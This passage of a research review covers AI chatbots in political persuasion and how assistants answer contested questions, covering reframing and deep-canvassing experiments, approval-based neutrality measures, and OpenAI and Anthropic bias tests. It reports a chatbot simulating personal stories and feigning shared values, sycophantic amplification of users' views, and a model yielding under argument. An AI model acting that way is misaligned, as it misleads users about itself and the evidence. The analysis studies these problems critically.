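This seems to conflict with Hruschka and Appel's finding that manner made the difference. But they compared two ways of arguing an opposing case, while the synthetic-contact experiment compared a conversation about politics with one about pets. Both results could hold if a cold manner can spoil a political conversation, but a warm one doesn't improve political feelings unless people also learn something about their opponents.

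Giving a chatbot a party label also raises a question of honesty, because a chatbot cannot belong to a party. One that plays a Republican who agrees with Democrats on an issue may mislead people if few Republicans do. If many do, it corrects a mistake, since people often overestimate how extreme the other side is. A system could make the same point without playing a role by telling people what share of the other party agrees with them.

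### Arguing from the listener's own values

Moral reframing keeps the conclusion but changes the reasons for it. A chatbot might argue to Ben that a higher minimum wage rewards hard work and makes families less dependent on the state, instead of using the arguments that persuade supporters of an increase, such as fairness to the low-paid. The conclusion is still in his latitude of rejection, but the argument starts from something he believes.

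*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) describes earlier research by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, in which people rarely reframed their arguments to suit their listeners, even when they could win a cash prize for being persuasive. They either didn't think of it or didn't know how. Reframing should be easier for a language model because it has been trained on arguments from every political camp.

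Researchers were automating the moral framing of arguments before modern chatbots. *The Moral Debater* (2022) describes a system that used a classifier to assign moral values to sentences and Project Debater, an IBM system, to produce arguments from them. Liberals and conservatives then ranked the arguments. Their rankings show which arguments they thought were effective, but don't measure whether the arguments changed their views.

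In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) measured the attitudes of 2,877 Americans, whom they randomly assigned in November 2024 to talk to GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. Everyone first answered a questionnaire about five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The chatbot used the answers to choose its arguments. It might cite medical associations to someone who valued authority, and religious teaching about human dignity to someone who valued purity.

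After about six exchanges, people who had talked to the chatbot felt 3.9 points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 5.5). Across all measures, support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations. A week later, the gain in warmth was 1.7 points, with an interval that included zero (−0.7 to 4.7).

The experiment shows that the conversation worked for a short time, but it doesn't show that moral reframing was the reason, because no group talked to a chatbot that used ordinary arguments. Crabtree and colleagues found stronger immediate effects when the chatbot's arguments matched the person's values more closely. But they didn't assign that match at random, and participants who were already cooperating may have given the chatbot more information to match its arguments to.

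Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave their models one of eight strategies, including moral reframing, storytelling and a basic instruction to "be as persuasive as you can". The basic instruction moved people by 8.34 points out of 100, and moral reframing did significantly worse.

The likely reason is that models make fewer factual claims when they appeal to values, and across the strategies each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Moral reframing could still help with people like Ben, because the experiment averaged over 707 issues and people of all views, and the models did not start with a questionnaire about each person's moral values. But anyone who wants to use it should have to show that it persuades the same listeners better than a plain argument does, and so far nobody has shown this for a chatbot.

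### Exchanging experiences without judgement

In deep canvassing, trained campaigners ask people about their experiences, listen without judging and share a story in return. According to Crabtree and colleagues, an earlier study found that these doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The method needs skilled volunteers and a lot of their time, so researchers hope AI can take over some of the work.

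In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 Americans to talk to an AI about either immigration or smartphones, in conversations with the same structure. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale. These effects are small, but the reduction in prejudice lasted longer than most effects on hostility.

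In the transcripts, attitudes changed most when the AI asked about a person's experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the AI then told an immigrant's story. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that instructing the AI to use deep canvassing or moral reframing persuaded people less than the basic instruction did. Their evidence is better on the general question because they assigned the strategies at random. But they measured agreement with political statements, and a story about one family may do more to change feelings about a group than views on a policy. Costello and colleagues also measured policy views, so the difference in measures can be only part of the explanation.

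Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, tried the method over social media to reduce prejudice against transgender people. Their scripted program detected the topic of each reply and chose from prepared messages, including accounts of other people's experiences. The estimated effects were positive and significant after statistical adjustment. But dropout differed between the groups, and when the researchers allowed for the range of answers the missing people might have given, the possible effects included zero.

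Crabtree and colleagues had a similar problem. During the first survey, 12.2 percent of people assigned to the chatbot dropped out, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group, and more than half of each group was missing a week later. The results held after the researchers adjusted for this. But the people most irritated by a chatbot are the most likely to close the window, and they are the same people for whom its message was outside the range they would consider.

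A chatbot also has no experiences to exchange. Crabtree and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o allowed simulated personal stories, and in one conversation it spoke of "those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", as if it shared the participant's values. A listener who becomes more open because of a story or a shared value has some right to know whether it is real. Prepared accounts like those in the scripted program are easier to check, if they come from real people and the chatbot says whose experience it is describing.

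## How can an assistant answer contested questions so that opposing sides accept the answer?

An assistant has the best chance of satisfying both sides if it presents each side's case in terms that side would recognise. On questions of fact, satisfying both sides can conflict with accuracy, because some people will reject any accurate answer. OpenAI and Anthropic give their models rules meant to achieve both, but they test those rules mainly with AI graders, not by asking people who disagree with each other.

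A persuasive chatbot can tailor its message to one listener, but general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer both supporters and opponents of a policy, who often ask the same question.

### An answer that opponents can share

Ana, who mildly opposes a higher minimum wage, accepts statements E, F and G on the nine-statement scale. Ben, who campaigns against an increase, accepts G, H and I, so an assistant could defend G to both. But Carla, who campaigns for an increase, accepts only A, B and C, so whichever statement the assistant defends, at least one of the three will find it objectionable.

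The assistant can instead describe the main positions and the reasons people give for them. Ben and Carla might both call that description fair, because doing so doesn't commit either of them to the other's conclusion. In this sense, one answer can fall within several people's latitudes of acceptance even when no single position does.

Such an answer is still not completely neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that moderate views are themselves a political position and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. They propose ways to approximate neutrality, four of which apply to a single answer:

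- Refusal: the assistant declines to answer.
- Avoidance: it says something related. Asked what share of the budget should go to schools, it might give the ages of the pupils.
- Reasonable pluralism: it presents all reasonable viewpoints.
- Output transparency: it gives a slanted answer and labels the slant.

Refusal treats both sides alike but helps neither. Avoidance can introduce its own slant, since a reader may take the current level of school spending as a recommendation. Pluralism gives people the most information, but its answers can be long, and somebody has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable.

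Fisher and colleagues also consider a system's answers as a whole. Under "uniform neutrality", an assistant gives much the same answer whatever it knows about the user. Under "reflective neutrality", each user gets a system that shares their politics. Reflective neutrality might please everyone, but it could drive Ben and Carla further apart by giving them different arguments. A better target is one answer that both accept.

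### Measuring fairness by approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a way to measure whether opposing sides accept an answer. Researchers would show the answer to people on each side and ask whether it fairly represents their view, given that it may represent other views too. Among answers that each side approves of at the same rate, the best is the one with the highest rate. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and bases it partly on Wikipedia's policy that all the main participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately.

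Suppose an assistant could answer a question about raising the minimum wage in three ways. The approval figures are invented.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for an increase and briefly mentions the risks | 90% | 40% | 65% | 50 points |
| Sets out the best case on each side | 62% | 58% | 60% | 4 points |
| Declines to discuss the subject | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

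A company that maximised average approval would choose the first answer, which most opponents consider unfair. If supporters made up 80 percent of its users, the gap would widen, with average approval of 80 percent for the first answer and 61 percent for the second. Equal approval gives each side the same weight, regardless of its size.

Taken literally, though, a demand for exactly equal approval would select the refusal. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which applies the idea in a large human evaluation, has a definition that avoids this. Write s1 and s2 for the two sides' approval of an answer. The definition first discards any answer that another one beats on one side without doing worse on the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the most neutral of them is the one with the least imbalance, which for two sides we can measure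 as:

imbalance = |s1 − s2|

The refusal drops out because both sides prefer the second answer to it. Of the two that remain, the second has the smaller imbalance.

This rule can greatly lower one side's approval to raise the other's slightly. If one answer had the approval of 90 percent of supporters and 59 percent of opponents, and another had 60 percent of each, the rule would select the second. A designer might reasonably accept a small imbalance to avoid that loss.

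Even the best answer may not please many people. Stray points to the hostile media effect, in which people on both sides of a heated dispute see careful, balanced news stories as biased against them. He suggests that the best possible answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20 percent approval from each side. In the Sherifs' sorting experiments, committed people similarly placed ambiguous statements farther from their own position.

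Stray rejects the simpler idea of training an assistant never to change anyone's mind. Developers could do this by penalising any shift in users' voting intentions, but that would reward the model for hiding good arguments, or even lying, whenever the truth might persuade someone. Under his definition, an answer may be very persuasive as long as both sides agree it presents their views fairly.

### The developers' rules

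OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of October 2025, an assistant must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by selective emphasis, by leaving out viewpoints or by refusing to discuss a controversial subject. Its default answer depends on the kind of question:

- On factual questions, it should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
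- On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should give relevant context without taking a stance.
- On fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, it should say clearly that they are wrong.

These are defaults that users can change. If someone writes that taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change their mind, it should make the case for taxes. A developer who builds a product on the model can also tell it to argue one side, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this has happened. Two people could therefore ask the same model the same question through different apps and get opposing answers.

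Anthropic's rules for Claude are similar. The company describes *Claude's constitution* as the final authority on its vision for the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the constitution says Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) adds that Claude should avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and be able to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. This last requirement, known as the ideological Turing test, is close to Stray's survey question.

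Google's *Our approach* likewise says that people asking Gemini about divisive topics probably want a balanced presentation of several points of view.

### How the companies test their models

Both companies have published automated tests of these rules. OpenAI describes its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025).

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
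| Prompts | About 500, covering 100 topics in five versions, from charged liberal to charged conservative | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with each pair making similar requests from opposing sides |
| What counts as bias | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusal | Different depth, engagement or strength of evidence in the two answers |
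| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Scale | 0 to 1, lower is better | 0 to 100%, higher is better |
| Results | Worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o; GPT-5 models about 30% lower than earlier ones | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 Maverick 66% |

In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A month earlier, OpenAI had published results for a broader test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The test's 596 prompts cover the whole Model Spec, not just politics. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec on 87 percent of them, compared with 72 percent for GPT-4o.

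In OpenAI's test, its models showed little or no bias on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. When the models were biased, they typically gave a political opinion as their own, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's language. Amplifying the user's language is a form of sycophancy, and it is the failure most likely to push users on the two sides in opposite directions.

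OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates how common bias is in political responses. If 2 percent of responses concerned politics, for example, up to 0.5 percent of those could be biased.

Anthropic's main score compares two answers that would normally go to two different people. If a model writes an excellent one-sided essay for Carla and an equally good one for Ben, it counts as perfectly even-handed, although each of them has read only arguments for their own side. Anthropic therefore separately reports how often answers acknowledge opposing views, which was 46 percent of cases for Claude Opus 4.1 and 35 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of the prompts asked for a persuasive essay or a case for one side, so a low figure partly reflects models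 doing what users wanted. But in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, agreeable chatbots hardened opinions by giving one-sided facts, and a model with a high score for even-handedness could still do the same.

The comparison between companies is also rough. Anthropic tested Claude with its usual standing instructions, which include being even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Gemini still scored highest, so this difference cannot explain the whole ranking.

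An AI grader may be biased, particularly when the same company made the model it is grading. To check this, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same answers, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Human graders agreed with each other 85 percent of the time in a similar exercise. The AI graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

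Agreement between graders shows that they apply a rule consistently, but Ben and Carla might still find the answers unfair, since two models trained on similar text could overlook the same problems. Anthropic's test also covers only one reply to one prompt, so it would miss a model that starts out balanced but gives in as the user argues, as GPT-4o did in the debates Jiang and colleagues studied.

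### Do both sides see the answers as fair?

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the political slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Many of the models could take a more neutral stance when prompted, and more users trusted those answers.

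Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant. The hostile media effect can't explain this agreement, because it would lead Democrats to see a slant to the right. People may still have been influenced by chatbots' reputation for leaning left.

A perceived slant also doesn't prove that an answer is inaccurate or incomplete. If the evidence on a question favours one side, an accurate answer may look slanted to both sides. Ratings of perceived slant are good evidence about trust, so developers need them, but they cannot replace fact-checking.

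The improvement from prompting suggests that developers can make answers more acceptable without retraining their models. Acceptability also matters for persuasion, because DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people were harder to persuade after reading that ChatGPT favoured the other party.

### Writing a statement for a divided group

The Habermas Machine is the fullest test so far of AI-written statements designed to win endorsement from people who disagree with each other. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described it in the journal *Science* in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people should be able to take part in public debate as equals.

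Small groups of people in Britain considered divisive questions, on subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each member of the group wrote down their opinion.
2. A language model used the opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked a winner from those predicted rankings.
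4. The members read the winning statement and criticised it, and the system used their criticisms to write a revised version.

The third step is close to Stray's proposal for assistants. He suggests training a model to predict whether people on each side would approve of an answer, because surveying them about every answer would be impossible.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' positions also tended to converge after the discussion. The revised statements took account of dissenters' criticisms while reflecting the majority's view. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population.

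A 56 percent preference is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The convergence is also hard to attribute to the statements alone, since participants had spent time thinking about the question and responding to other people's views.

An assistant's job is in some ways harder than that of the Habermas Machine, which had each group member's views and could revise its statement after members objected. When Carla asks ChatGPT about the minimum wage, Ben is not there to say that the answer misrepresents him, so the model has to anticipate his objections. Carla also has no particular reason to want an answer Ben would accept, whereas people who join a group discussion know they are looking for common ground.

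The machine also selects statements by predicted endorsement, and none of the four steps checks whether they are true. This may not matter much for questions about values, but on a question of fact, a group could endorse a false statement.

### When one side rejects the facts

Seeking approval becomes false balance when an assistant weakens a well-supported answer to satisfy people who reject it. Suppose users ask whether human activity is warming the climate. Answering yes and explaining the evidence might win approval from 90 percent of people who accept the science and 30 percent of those who don't. Calling the question unsettled might win approval from 50 percent of each group. Neither answer has higher approval in both groups, so the rule of least imbalance selects the second answer, even though it is false.

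Fisher and colleagues warn of "both-sidesism", in which less credible views appear as valid as better-supported ones. They also warn that the quality of the available information may differ between political viewpoints, so an assistant aiming for balance might have to draw on misinformation.

Stray's partial reply is that if people on each side value accuracy and completeness, the answer with the highest equal approval is also likely to be one of the most rigorous. His survey question also helps, because it asks whether an answer represents people's view fairly, not whether it agrees with them. Someone who doubts that humans are warming the climate might accept that an answer stated their reasons correctly, even if it then explained why nearly all climate scientists reject them. But many people would probably not separate fairness from agreement. The defence depends on how people respond,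 which researchers would have to test topic by topic.

Stray would also include only "significant" positions, meaning those that many people hold or that affect many people. This rule still admits popular errors, which are the errors that matter most in politics. It might exclude the claim that the Earth is flat, although he is hesitant even about that.

The companies deal with the problem by asking for balance only on some questions. Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI tells its models to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing perspective exists. The models may explain that no evidence supports a theory, but should not condemn it wholesale or try to persuade the user. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants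 should handle false or unsupported premises in users' questions.

These rules are better than approval alone, but they leave difficult judgements to the model and the company that trains it. Anthropic's rule depends on deciding when a consensus exists, which is often what the two sides disagree about. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, models should give each position attention in proportion to both how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. These two standards conflict when a popular position is wrong, and how much space it should get then depends on which standard the model gives more weight.

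OpenAI's distinction between explaining and persuading is also less clear than it sounds. Chatbots persuade largely by supplying facts, so an assistant that explains the evidence on climate change will probably change some minds even if it isn't trying to. A rule against persuasion can sensibly forbid pressure and selective evidence, but it cannot and should not stop good evidence from changing minds.

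An assistant can separate the factual parts of a contested question from the parts that depend on values. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on what happened to jobs after the last increase and partly on how much risk to jobs is worth accepting for higher pay. If good evidence shows that no jobs were lost, the assistant should say so equally plainly to both sides. It can then explain why a larger increase might have different effects and set out the competing views on pay, risk and the role of the state. Approval ratings are a useful guide to how well the assistant presents those views and whether the whole answer sounds respectful, but they should not decide what it says about the evidence.

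Ben may well rate such an answer poorly, but the experiments on corrections suggest that it is unlikely to make him more opposed to an increase. A developer who puts accuracy first will therefore usually lose only some of Ben's approval.
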